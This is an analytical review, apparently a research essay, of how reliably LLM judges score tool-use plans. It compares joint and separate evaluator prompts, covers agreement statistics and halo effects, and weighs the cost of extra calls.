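Han and colleagues used kappa because a judge can correlate well with people and still give the wrong scores. In one of their illustrations, a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points lower than humans has a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45.

Triplet ranking agreement also can't detect a judge that is uniformly too harsh, because a judge that takes five points off every plan will still put each lineage in the right order. Constant harshness doesn't matter when choosing between two versions of a plan, and it wouldn't change a ranking of planning models either. Harshness that varies could change that ranking, for example if the judge is stricter with long plans or with one model's style of writing. Nathan and colleagues compare 14 planning models by their average scores over 500 queries, and rankings within a lineage can't rule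 out this kind of bias. A small set of plans from different queries and models, scored in points by humans, would test for it more directly.

Agreement on each metric also doesn't establish that the total is right. The pipeline in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) poses a similar problem because it combines several LLM decisions into each final label, and the label could be wrong even if most of those decisions were correct. Raters therefore checked the final labels.

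### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Adjudication turns two people's labels into one. Most studies do something similar, often by taking the median of several ratings, and then treat the result as the truth. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* how this can make an LLM judge look better than the people it imitates.

They re-analyzed three collections of human ratings: 1,163 summaries of code with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) with six each, and 124 pieces of Java code with nine each. They sorted the items by how much the raters agreed, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two raters and counts small disagreements less than large ones.

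One criterion for commit messages was how well the message explains the reason for a change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. On those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a median cancels out many individual errors and is easier to match than another person's rating. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

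The second distortion comes from selecting disputed items. On code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while human agreement was close to zero, even after the correction for the median. To test whether the model's lead was real, the researchers used one human rater as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human "judge" then led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, about as much as GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.43 in both languages. Selecting items because certain raters disagree on them guarantees that those raters will look unreliable, and almost any other rater will look more reliable by comparison.

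Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, though the gap was sometimes small or not significant. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently do better.

The contact-center study has too few annotators for most of these corrections. He and colleagues need at least four raters to get a useful median after leaving one out, and at least six to select the disputed items with one group and measure agreement with another. With two annotators, a developer can still compare the judge with each person separately, as *SLR-Eval* does, and show the results for agreed and disputed items side by side. Both require keeping the original labels after adjudication. In the contact-center data, about 150 of the 1,680 items were in dispute, and the final labels for those items largely reflect one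 senior annotator's opinion.

### What 80 queries can resolve

Nathan and colleagues report a confidence interval for agreement between their annotators but not for the judges, and they don't say how many comparisons each percentage is based on. For step executability, the main judge's agreement with the annotators is 79.43%. If that were based on 80 independent triplets, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 69% to 87%.

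Counting pairs would give 240 comparisons, but they wouldn't be independent, because a judge that ranks A below B and B below C has already ranked A below C. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 74% to 84%. The exact count is unknown because 79.43% doesn't correspond to a whole number of matches out of either 80 or 240.

Comparing two judges on the same triplets is easier than these wide intervals suggest, because triplets on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the comparison. A ten-point gap on 80 triplets is a difference of eight. If the judges' results differ on 12 triplets and the better judge is right on 10 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they differ on 16 and the better judge is right on 12, the gap is still eight triplets, but that probability rises to about 8%. Distinguishing these cases requires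 each judge's result on every triplet, not just the overall percentages.

The confidence intervals also assume that the queries are new to the evaluators. The researchers describe the 80 queries as held out in one place and as material for tuning in another. If they adjusted the prompts in response to disagreements on these queries, agreement on new ones would probably be somewhat lower.

Small validation sets are common. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labeled 30 model responses each, so two people labeled each of the 90 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between two humans. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people's labels overlapped on only 30 items. Kappa was 0.395 between the humans and between 0.405 and 0.469 for the judge with each human. With 30 items and chance agreement near one half, the margin of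 error on such a kappa is around ±0.3, so these figures are too imprecise to show whether the judge agreed with the humans more than they agreed with each other.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* is a better example of how to report agreement, although its sample isn't large. Five experts labeled 135 items, and the researchers give the judge's kappa for each measure with a margin of error, next to the range of kappas between pairs of experts. On validity, for example, the judge's kappa was 0.82 and the experts' ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge's agreement was level with that of the two experts who agreed least with each other.

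If a plan evaluator agrees with human annotators about 80% of the time, estimating that agreement to within five percentage points takes about 250 independent queries. An annotator who ranked three plans per query on seven metrics would have to provide 5,250 labels. Nathan and colleagues' public dataset could save some of the preparation, since it includes 100 queries with lineages revised by hand. It doesn't include rankings for each metric, so a developer would still have to collect those.

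## Testing separate evaluators against one prompt that scores everything

Nathan and colleagues tested the joint prompt and the seven separate evaluators on the validation queries, each with and without the reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 did all the judging at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer instead of sampling from several.

The separate evaluators agreed with the annotators more often than the single prompt did on all seven metrics, with and without the reference plan. The table gives triplet ranking agreement with the annotators, in percent.

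| Metric | Joint, no reference | Separate, no reference | Joint, with reference | Separate, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 62.74 | 96.00 | 67.81 | 97.3 |
| Format | 39.21 | 93.46 | 53.85 | 94.02 |
| Step executability | 58.36 | 72.55 | 60.24 | 79.43 |
| Query adherence | 39.84 | 75.82 | 47.52 | 85.42 |
| Redundancy | 53.00 | 85.63 | 56.33 | 88.85 |
| Tool-prompt alignment | 49.02 | 65.36 | 52.94 | 81.29 |
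| Tool-usage completeness | 11.76 | 60.13 | 42.79 | 94.12 |
| Unweighted mean | 44.8 | 78.4 | 54.5 | 88.6 |

Nathan and colleagues don't report averages for this test. The last row is a plain mean of the seven metrics, without the weights the researchers use for a plan's total score. Using separate evaluators instead of the joint prompt raises this mean by 33.6 points without a reference plan and 34.1 points with one. Providing a reference plan raises it much less, by 9.7 points for the joint prompt and 10.2 for the separate evaluators.

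On average, splitting the prompt and adding a reference plan each produce about the same gain whether or not the other change is in place. If a developer could make only one of the changes, splitting the prompt would be the better choice on these figures, because the separate evaluators without a reference plan beat the joint prompt with one on every metric, by 24 points on average. This matters most for live questions, which have no reference plan.

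### Which metrics gain most and least

Without a reference plan, format gains the most from separate evaluators (54 points), followed by tool-usage completeness (48). With a reference plan, tool-usage completeness gains the most (51 points), followed by format (40). Dependency, query adherence and redundancy gain between 29 and 38 points in both cases.

Step executability gains the least in both modes, 14 points without the reference plan and 19 with it. It was the joint prompt's second-best metric, but it is the separate evaluators' worst when they are given the reference plan. Tool-prompt alignment gains the second least, 16 points without the plan and 28 with it.

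With the reference plan, separate evaluators make about 92% fewer errors than the joint prompt on dependency and 90% fewer on tool-usage completeness, but only 48% fewer on step executability.

If each percentage came from 80 independent triplets, the difference between two percentages would have a margin of error of 11 to 15 points, depending on the metric. Chance therefore can't explain the overall gap, but it could explain the 14-point gain on step executability. The 16-point gain on tool-prompt alignment is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

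### Does "reduced interference" explain the gap?

Nathan and colleagues attribute the difference to "reduced interference" when the judge considers each metric alone. Under this explanation, when a model scores seven metrics in one response, its reasoning about one affects its scores for the others, possibly through a halo effect or confusion between the rules.

The lineage about unresolved calls shows how a joint judge could mix up the rules. The judge should fault the lineage's first plan under tool-prompt alignment for asking T2S to detect a change in sentiment, then assume under step executability that T2S can do it. A separate executability judge doesn't have to apply the first rule.

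The researchers infer interference from the gap between the separate evaluators and the single prompt, but the pattern across metrics doesn't fit that explanation very well. Executability and alignment depend on directly opposed assumptions, so a joint prompt should make those two the hardest to keep apart, yet they gained the least from separate evaluators. Format, which depends on mechanical rules about quotation marks, parentheses and placeholders, gained the most when no reference plan was provided.

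Another explanation is that the separate prompts include rules the judge couldn't infer from a short definition of each metric. A definition of "format" doesn't imply that (1, 2) is a violation while (1) and (2) would be fine, and a definition of tool-usage completeness doesn't imply that a plan should get full marks if it leaves out both halves of a required pair. These two metrics have some of the oddest rules and the largest gains. Executability doesn't fit this explanation well either, because its limit of three trigger phrases is just as arbitrary. The judge may still have trouble deciding what counts as a phrase, even when given the rule.

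Stored scores would allow a more direct test. In the refund lineage, the two-step and four-step plans both earn full marks for format, dependency and redundancy, so they should tie on those metrics. A joint judge affected by interference would tend to score the four-step plan higher on them too, because that plan is better in other ways. If the separate evaluators made this mistake less often, that would support the interference explanation. Nathan and colleagues save their evaluators' outputs and could check this, but they left the scores out of the public dataset.

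### What else changed along with the number of calls

Each separate prompt contains detailed rules for its metric and its own worked examples. The researchers describe the joint prompt in one sentence, saying that it defines all seven metrics and asks for a score and a rationale for each. Their appendix includes the full text of the seven separate prompts and the overall judge's prompt but not the joint prompt, so readers can't tell whether the joint prompt included the trigger-phrase limit, the placeholder rules or any examples.

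For four of the metrics, the appendix also gives only the version of the separate prompt that includes the reference plan, so the exact wording used to produce their reference-free scores is missing.

This is the most serious problem with the test because it affects all 14 comparisons between joint and separate scoring. They show that these seven prompts did better than this joint prompt, but not that making seven calls was the reason. The problem matters less for the effect of the reference plan, as long as each design kept the same rules in both modes.

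Research on other tasks suggests that changing a judge's prompt can greatly improve its agreement with human annotators without any extra calls. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model's choices of the better of two answers with those of human annotators. On content-generation tasks, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the model graded the answers against a list of criteria before giving its verdict in the same call. If chance agreement was between a third and a half, this is a rise of 15 to 20 percentage points in raw agreement. On summarization, adding criteria raised kappa only from 0.61 to 0.68.

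*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a small experiment with more detailed judge instructions on TopicalChat, a dataset of rated conversations. The added detail made the judge's scores vary less when the prompt was reworded, but it improved the judge's measured reliability only marginally.

Small changes in a prompt's strictness can also matter. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a piece of AI-generated work met a written criterion, and compared the answers with human labels. When they rewrote the prompt to require that the work meet the criterion explicitly and completely, one model's score rose by 11.8 points and another's fell by 9.2 on records of coding agents' work. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 1.

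These effects are all smaller than 34 points. But the contact-center rules are more unusual than most criteria, so leaving them out of a prompt could do more harm.

Three smaller differences could also have favored the separate evaluators. The first is how much text the judge reads. According to the published prompts, the dependency, format and redundancy evaluators see only the candidate plan, whereas a joint prompt has to include everything that any of the seven metrics needs. If the extra text makes the model less accurate, separate calls would help even if scoring one metric didn't affect the scores for the others. This possibility weakens the researchers' explanation for the gap, but a developer who splits the prompt benefits either way.

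The separate evaluators can also write more reasoning. Nathan and colleagues limit each evaluator response to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so seven responses can total more than 28,000 tokens per plan. A single judge that wrote a 40-token comment on every step for every metric would need about 1,400 tokens for a five-step plan and about 4,200 for a fifteen-step plan, which is more than one response allows. Most plans are short, so the limit probably did little harm. But a model that has to cover seven metrics may still write less about each one, and so check each one less carefully.

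The form of the score could matter more. Most of the separate evaluators count violations, so two plans without faults both get full marks and tie. If the joint prompt let the judge choose any number, the judge might have given one sound plan 0.90 and another 0.85. When the annotators have ranked two plans as equal, a strict count of agreement treats even that small difference as an error. The joint prompt's 11.76% on tool-usage completeness looks like this kind of failure, because many questions don't require a pair of tools, and on those all three plans should tie.

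This problem affects the gap in both modes, especially on metrics where ties are common. It wouldn't affect results for pairs where the annotators ranked one plan above the other, but the researchers don't report those separately. The joint judge may have been reasonably good at spotting real differences but bad at recognizing ties.

### Tuning on the validation queries

Nathan and colleagues may have tuned their prompts on the 80 validation queries, which would raise the figures in all four columns. This would bias the comparison between designs only if they tuned one design's prompts more than the other's.

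The researchers used the separate, reference-based evaluators in their main experiments, so they had the most reason to improve that version. Seven long prompts also have more places to add a rule that fixes a particular disagreement. The figures in the last column, and the gap between them and the joint prompt's figures, are therefore the most doubtful.

Tuning is unlikely to have produced the whole gap. To do so, the revised wording would have had to correct about a third of all comparisons on these 80 queries and then fail to help on similar ones. Tuning is somewhat less likely to have affected the comparison without a reference plan, since the researchers had less reason to perfect a version they didn't plan to use. It could still have had some effect, because the two versions probably share most of their rules.

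### The reference plan is one of the plans to rank

The reference plan is also the last of the three plans in each triplet, so a reference-based judge receives it twice, once as the standard and once as a candidate. The judge can therefore identify the best candidate just by matching identical text.

Suppose the annotators ranked three plans in strict order on some metric. A judge that gave their top plan the highest score and ordered the other two at random would get both comparisons involving the top plan right, and the remaining one right half the time. Its average agreement with the annotators would be 83%, compared with 50% for random ordering. That is higher than the separate evaluators' agreement on step executability and tool-prompt alignment.

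The same shortcut causes errors when plans tie. The refund plans should be equal on format, dependency and redundancy, so putting the matching plan alone at the top gets two of the three comparisons wrong. Overall, the shortcut could raise or lower the published figures, depending on how often the last revision improved the metric being scored.

The duplicate mainly casts doubt on the 10-point gain from the reference plan. Part of that gain may come from the judge matching a plan to its exact copy. This wouldn't help with plans from a new planning model, which seldom match the reference word for word. The duplicate also makes the absolute values in the last two columns a less reliable guide to how the judge would perform in use.

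The shortcut of matching the reference plan casts less doubt on the gap between joint and separate scoring. The 33.6-point gap without a reference plan is unaffected, because the judge had nothing to match. When the reference plan was provided, both designs could use the shortcut on four of the metrics. On the other three (dependency, format and redundancy), only the joint judge could have used it, because the published separate prompts don't include the reference plan. The separate evaluators still led on those three by an average of 34 points.

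### The missing control

To find out whether separate calls help, a researcher would have to give the judge the same rules and examples in one call and in seven. Nathan and colleagues tested two of the four possible combinations, assuming that their joint prompt contained only short definitions:

| | One call | Seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | The joint prompt | Missing |
| Full rules and examples | Missing | The separate evaluators |

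The most useful missing test would put the full rules in one call. If its scores agreed with the annotators' nearly 89% of the time when the prompt included the reference plan, the longer rules would explain the published gap, and a developer could get the same quality with a seventh of the calls. If agreement stayed near 54%, the gap would be due to using separate evaluators. The other missing test, short definitions in seven calls, would show whether separation helps when the judge has little guidance.

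The full joint prompt would need to put each metric's assumptions under that metric's heading, so that "assume the tool can do this" clearly applied only to executability. If the judge still applied one metric's assumptions to another, that would be the kind of interference the researchers have in mind. The joint prompt should also ask for a count of violations, as the separate prompts do, and allow enough room for a full explanation of each score. Giving every separate evaluator the same material as the joint judge would remove the difference in inputs. The order of the metrics should vary between runs in case the judge treats early and late ones differently.

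The comparison requires few LLM calls. Scoring three plans for each of 80 queries takes 240 calls with a joint prompt, or 1,680 with separate prompts. Running the full joint prompt both with and without the reference plan would take 480 calls and no new human labels, though a fresh set of queries would also address the doubts about tuning.

### The same criteria in one call or several

Researchers have run this kind of control on other tasks, and the study by Peng and colleagues is the closest match because it uses human labels. Their benchmark has 2,458 items, each pairing a piece of work with one yes-or-no criterion. Two groups of people independently labeled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808, close to the figures for the contact-center annotators. Peng and colleagues score each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on criteria the work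 meets and on criteria it doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.

Peng and colleagues tested six models on a fifth of the benchmark, giving them either one criterion per call or several. For research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, combining criteria changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. For records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Peng and colleagues attribute this loss to the evidence being scattered across tool calls, edits and failed attempts.

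A tool-use plan is usually a few hundred tokens long, much shorter than either kind of text. At that length, one call should do almost as well as seven, and most of the 34 points should come from the rules, the examples and the form of the scores.

But there are reasons to expect a larger effect for plans. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, so each remaining criterion requires one decision. Six of the seven contact-center metrics require counting faults across a plan's steps. A joint judge grading a five-step plan therefore has to make about 30 decisions in one response, under assumptions that sometimes contradict each other. The benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can switch assumptions partway through.

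Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, made a similar comparison with answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and the judge marked each criterion true or false, either in a separate call or in one call for the whole list. Judging the whole list in one call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. When the researchers asked for the same judgment five times, the verdicts from these joint calls also agreed with each other less often in seven of the eight.

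The smaller judge, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, marked more criteria as true when it scored the whole list at once. The increase occurred at every position but was larger in the early and middle parts of the list than near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. The correct answers in this study came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people, so the results measure how far each setup departs from those models' majority judgment.

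This leniency suggests one way a joint prompt could fail on plans. A judge that overlooks faults in early metrics would give sound and faulty plans the same marks and so miss real differences between them, whereas a free choice of scores could produce false differences. Either kind of mistake lowers agreement, so the published percentages don't distinguish between them.

The effect of joint scoring also varies by model. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, it varied even though the joint prompt included an instruction to analyze each criterion independently. A developer should therefore run the comparison on the model that will do the judging.

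Some evaluation software already makes it easy to compare separate evaluators with a single prompt. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) can read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, and they return one verdict per criterion either way. The researchers used separate judgments for their main results, citing the risk of halo effects, and ran the whole-rubric mode to compare the judges fairly with another type of model.

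### One judge model for the comparison, and an old one

Nathan and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a judge, but only with separate evaluators and the reference plan. This shows that the separate prompts can work with a model from another company. Without joint scores from GPT-5, it can't confirm the gap between joint and separate scoring, so that comparison depends entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.

Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Newer models may be better at keeping seven sets of rules apart, which would shrink the gap. The results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since their stronger judge lost less from joint scoring. But in the coding results from Peng and colleagues, all six models, including recent ones such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call.

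Two successors to the contact-center judges did well on the same benchmark when given one criterion per call. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on research reports and 89.4 on coding records, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.4 and 83.0. Measured against the final labels, the human labelers averaged 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the coding records. Peng and colleagues didn't test either model with several criteria per call.

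Newer judges don't match people on every task, either. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two human evaluators independently chose the better of two answers to each of 120 health queries and agreed on 110. The LLM judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, agreed with the evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other. A current model could make single-prompt scoring of plans more accurate and still not match the annotators, so a new test should use the same model for the separate evaluators and the single prompt.

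## Why separate judgements may agree better, and what other rating tasks show

Nathan and colleagues attribute their gap of about 34 points to "reduced interference". Interference could mean any of four faults in a judge that scores several metrics at once, and each fault would leave its own pattern in the scores. Researchers have looked for some of these patterns in ratings of essays, chatbot answers and records of agents at work, and their results only partly support using a separate call for each metric.

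### Four ways a joint prompt could go wrong

The oldest possible explanation is the halo effect. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined how army officers rated their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more strongly correlated than such different qualities plausibly could be, as if each rater had formed one opinion of the man and let it influence every score.

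Anchoring can occur even if the judge has no general opinion of the plan. A language model generates each part of its response based on the text so far, so a low score for dependency can influence the score it then gives for format. In *Large Language Models Are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara reported this effect when a model rated several qualities of a summary in one response.

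A judge may also mix up the criteria. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged texts in ways that should have affected only one quality and found that models gave lower scores for other qualities too. Finally, seven sets of rules and examples may be too much for the judge to apply at once, so it skips some.

| Fault | Expected pattern in joint scores | Effect of separate calls |
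|---|---|---|
| Halo | Every metric leans toward the judge's overall opinion, in whatever order the metrics come | Some reduction, though each judge still reads the whole plan |
| Anchoring | The first metric is unaffected, and later ones drift toward earlier scores | Removes it |
| Criterion confusion | Errors cluster on metrics with similar definitions | Helps if each prompt marks the boundary clearly |
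| Overload | The judge misses more faults as the rules get longer | Removes most of it |

One result from the previous section counts against anchoring as the main cause. In joint calls, the smaller judge tested by Zhang and colleagues became more lenient even on the first criterion, which has no earlier score to anchor on, so something else must have caused the change there.

These faults are hard to distinguish using scores alone. The judges in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) compared chatbot answers and stated which they preferred overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the chatbots, the style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while conciseness correlated only weakly and safety hardly varied. The judges' overall opinion may have influenced their style ratings, which would be halo. But style could equally have driven the overall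 opinion, or the better chatbots could also have been the better writers. The experiment had no separate calls for comparison, so it can't show that the joint format caused this pattern.

The judge's written reasons are not much help either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on LLM judges, warns that their output often looks coherent and plausible even when wrong. A joint judge can write a paragraph for each of the seven metrics without having assessed them separately.

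An example from *Multi-Crit* shows how this can happen. A user asked for the hair color and style of a man in a photograph, and for his age bracket as a single decade. The first answer gave one decade but added invented details about "period attire". The second described only what was visible but gave an age range spanning two decades. Human annotators preferred the first on completeness and the second on factual accuracy.

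OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with both verdicts when it judged the criteria in separate calls. In a joint call, it judged completeness first, where it faulted the second answer for its age range and praised the period attire as a contextual cue. It then repeated the complaint about age range under factual accuracy and again preferred the first answer. So a reason carried over from one criterion to the next, along with the score. This looks like both anchoring and criterion confusion, though it is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

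### Judges show halo, but so do people

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo directly. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam, on five competencies, and each model gave all five scores in one call. A statistical model estimated each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each competency's difficulty, and used these estimates to predict every score. Sunkavalli measured halo by how strongly the prediction errors on different competencies correlate. If the correlation is zero, an unexpectedly high score on one competency does not help predict the errors on the others.

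The judges averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered a comparison with trained human raters, whose scores came from a different set of essays in English. The human baseline was 0.15, so the judges appeared to show more halo than people.

That comparison mixed two exams, two languages and two rubrics, so Sunkavalli ran another in which the judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The result reversed:

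| Essay set | Judges' range (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people, but this doesn't prove that judges have less halo than people. The same human raters' halo scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only them, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the judges. Sunkavalli also ordered the second comparison only after seeing the first one's result, and calls the question unresolved.

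Separate calls reduced halo when six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with one call per competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. In the joint calls, the judges had to return five bare numbers in at most 100 tokens, with no room to reason first, which probably made it easiest for a first impression to influence every score. A joint plan judge that writes a rationale for each metric may have less halo to remove.

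The experiment measured halo in the separate calls but not their agreement with human scores, and less halo doesn't guarantee better agreement. Across the twelve judges, the published figures for halo and for agreement on each competency are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). Two of Meta's Llama models tied for the best agreement, one with a halo of 0.38 and the other with 0.16. The judges also differed greatly in harshness, which could hide a modest effect of halo on agreement.

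The human scores on the Brazilian essays had a halo of 0.48, higher than that of every judge but one. If the labels contain halo, removing a judge's halo may lower its agreement with them. The contact-center labels were ranked one metric at a time, so they should agree better with a judge that works the same way. A company that takes its labels from quick, general-purpose reviews could get the opposite result.

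### The same criteria, together and apart

*Multi-Crit* tested this more directly, by having judges assess the same criteria in one call and in several. Its benchmark has 425 prompts, each with an image and two answers, and 1,425 human verdicts on which answer is better by a particular criterion. Three annotators judged each pair, one criterion at a time. The researchers kept mainly pairs in which one answer was better on some criteria and worse on others, so a judge that lets one opinion decide every criterion will do badly.

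The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four models, first with separate calls and then with a joint prompt. It also gives the percentage of mixed pairs on which the judge detected a trade-off, meaning that it preferred different answers on at least two criteria where the humans had done so.

| Model | Correct, open-ended tasks | Correct, reasoning tasks | Trade-offs noticed, open-ended | Trade-offs noticed, reasoning |
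|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9 | 69.8 → 63.2 | 66.0 → 38.8 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 78.9 → 82.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8 | 80.9 → 75.6 | 64.6 → 58.7 | 83.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1 | 73.1 → 71.0 | 66.5 → 62.6 | 75.9 → 56.9 |

Joint prompting lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons, and the average change across all eight was a drop of 1.5 points. GPT-5 did slightly better with the joint prompt on both kinds of task. The reasoning tasks have only 425 verdicts from 126 prompts, so changes of two or three points there could easily be due to chance.

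The number of trade-offs noticed fell in seven of the eight comparisons, sometimes by far more than accuracy did. The researchers attribute this to a model writing its verdicts in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context. Random error may also explain part of the fall, because separate calls make separate random errors, and a random disagreement between two criteria counts as noticing a trade-off. A judge that tossed a coin for every criterion would notice at least half of the trade-offs. GPT-4o noticed only 38.8% on open-ended tasks with the joint prompt, so its verdicts must have depended on one another.

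This is good evidence that joint prompts can make a judge's verdicts more uniform, but much weaker evidence that they make the verdicts less accurate. On open-ended tasks, three of the four models got every criterion right for more prompts when they judged the criteria together than when they judged them in separate calls.

A larger comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, found even less difference. It used nine sets of human-rated texts, including chemistry answers, learners' essays, health advice and chatbot replies. Three lower-priced models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) made 5,003 judgments, once with a call for each criterion and once with a call for each text. Both runs used the same wording for the criteria, without examples.

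Joint scoring did better in 13 of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets), worse in 11 and the same in three. Only four differences had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Two of these favored separate calls. With joint scoring, Luna did 5.3 points worse on long answers to questions from Reddit, and Gemini did 4.5 points worse on general assistant replies. The two largest differences favored joint scoring, which raised accuracy on the learners' essays from 14.1% to 20.0% for Luna and from 29.8% to 35.9% for Gemini. Without the essays, each model's average effect was about one point or less and could not be distinguished from zero.

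Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls their default, citing Thorndike's work on the halo effect, the two early LLM studies, and *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). Their own accuracy figures give little support to that choice, but their main conclusions, about whether a cheaper type of model can replace LLM judges, held whether or not the calls were separate.

The two designs were similarly accurate, but their verdicts differed. Switching from one design to the other changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 22.6% of DeepSeek's and 11.6% of Gemini's. Some of that is randomness, since repeating identical joint requests on a sample of the texts changed between 7% and 14% of the verdicts. The rest probably comes from the design, though the two main runs were also eight days apart. Accuracy stayed similar because joint scoring fixed about as many errors as it introduced.

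If having too many criteria overloaded the judge, joint scoring should do worst on the sets with the most criteria. On the set with the most, ten per conversation, joint scoring changed the three models' accuracy by 0, −2.6 and +3.0 points, though these figures are imprecise because the set has only 25 conversations. On a larger set, with eight criteria for each chatbot reply, the changes were +3.0, +0.5 and −1.3 points. But each of these criteria is a single sentence of at most 13 words. A joint plan judge with full instructions would need seven pages of rules and examples, and this experiment can't show how well a model would apply instructions that long.

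### When a leak between scores helps

The gain from joint scoring on essays seems odd if halo is always harmful. Both models were much harsher than the human raters, and joint scoring made them a little less harsh, which explains some of the gain. Luna's results on individual traits suggest another reason. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion, which had been the best of the three. This might happen if the joint call pulled the trait scores closer together.

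A simple model shows when that kind of pull is useful. Suppose a text has true scores on two criteria, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The judge reads each score with an independent random error of variance σ². In a joint call, it then moves each score a fraction w of the way toward the other. The average squared error of a score is

error = 2w²(1 − ρ) + σ²(1 − 2w + 2w²)

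The first term is the harm from mixing two different qualities. The second is the random error, which falls because the judge is in effect averaging two readings. With σ² = 0.1 and w = 1/4, the leak reduces the error from 0.1 to about 0.088 if the criteria are closely related (ρ = 0.8), but raises it to about 0.188 if they are unrelated (ρ = 0).

Essay traits are much more closely related than plan metrics. A student with a good vocabulary usually has good syntax as well, but a plan can have perfect placeholders and fail to answer the question, or use ideal tools with a broken dependency list. The same amount of leakage could therefore help an essay judge and seriously harm a plan judge. This is a reason not to apply the findings on essays directly to plans, and to favor separate evaluators for rubrics like the contact-center one.

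### What the extra calls cost

Using one call per criterion multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 in the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, but the bill rose much less:

| Judge | One call per text | One call per criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.23 |

The main reason is that most of the cost comes from the judge's output, and the judge has to reason about and explain every criterion in either design. Joint scoring reduced the models' output by only about a third. Providers also charge less for the opening of a prompt when it matches a recent one, and the separate calls all began with the same long instructions. Without that discount, Luna's ratio would have been 2.36. The ratio tends to rise with the number of criteria, but even with ten criteria per conversation,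 Gemini's separate calls cost only 2.47 times as much as joint scoring.

For plans, the extra cost could be smaller still. A joint prompt with the full contact-center rules would contain all seven sets of instructions, so both designs would send each set once per plan, and separate calls would repeat only the shared material. For a 300-token plan, seven calls send 1,800 more plan tokens than one call. At Luna's undiscounted price of $0.20 per million input tokens, that comes to 18 cents for 500 plans. Reference plans and tool descriptions would add to this, and each judge may write more when its response covers only one metric.

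The order of the prompt affects the discount. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so the separate calls about one text shared only the general instructions, and the text cost full price every time. A plan evaluator has long rules and short plans, so its prompt should begin with the rules, which stay the same for all 500 plans, and end with the plan.

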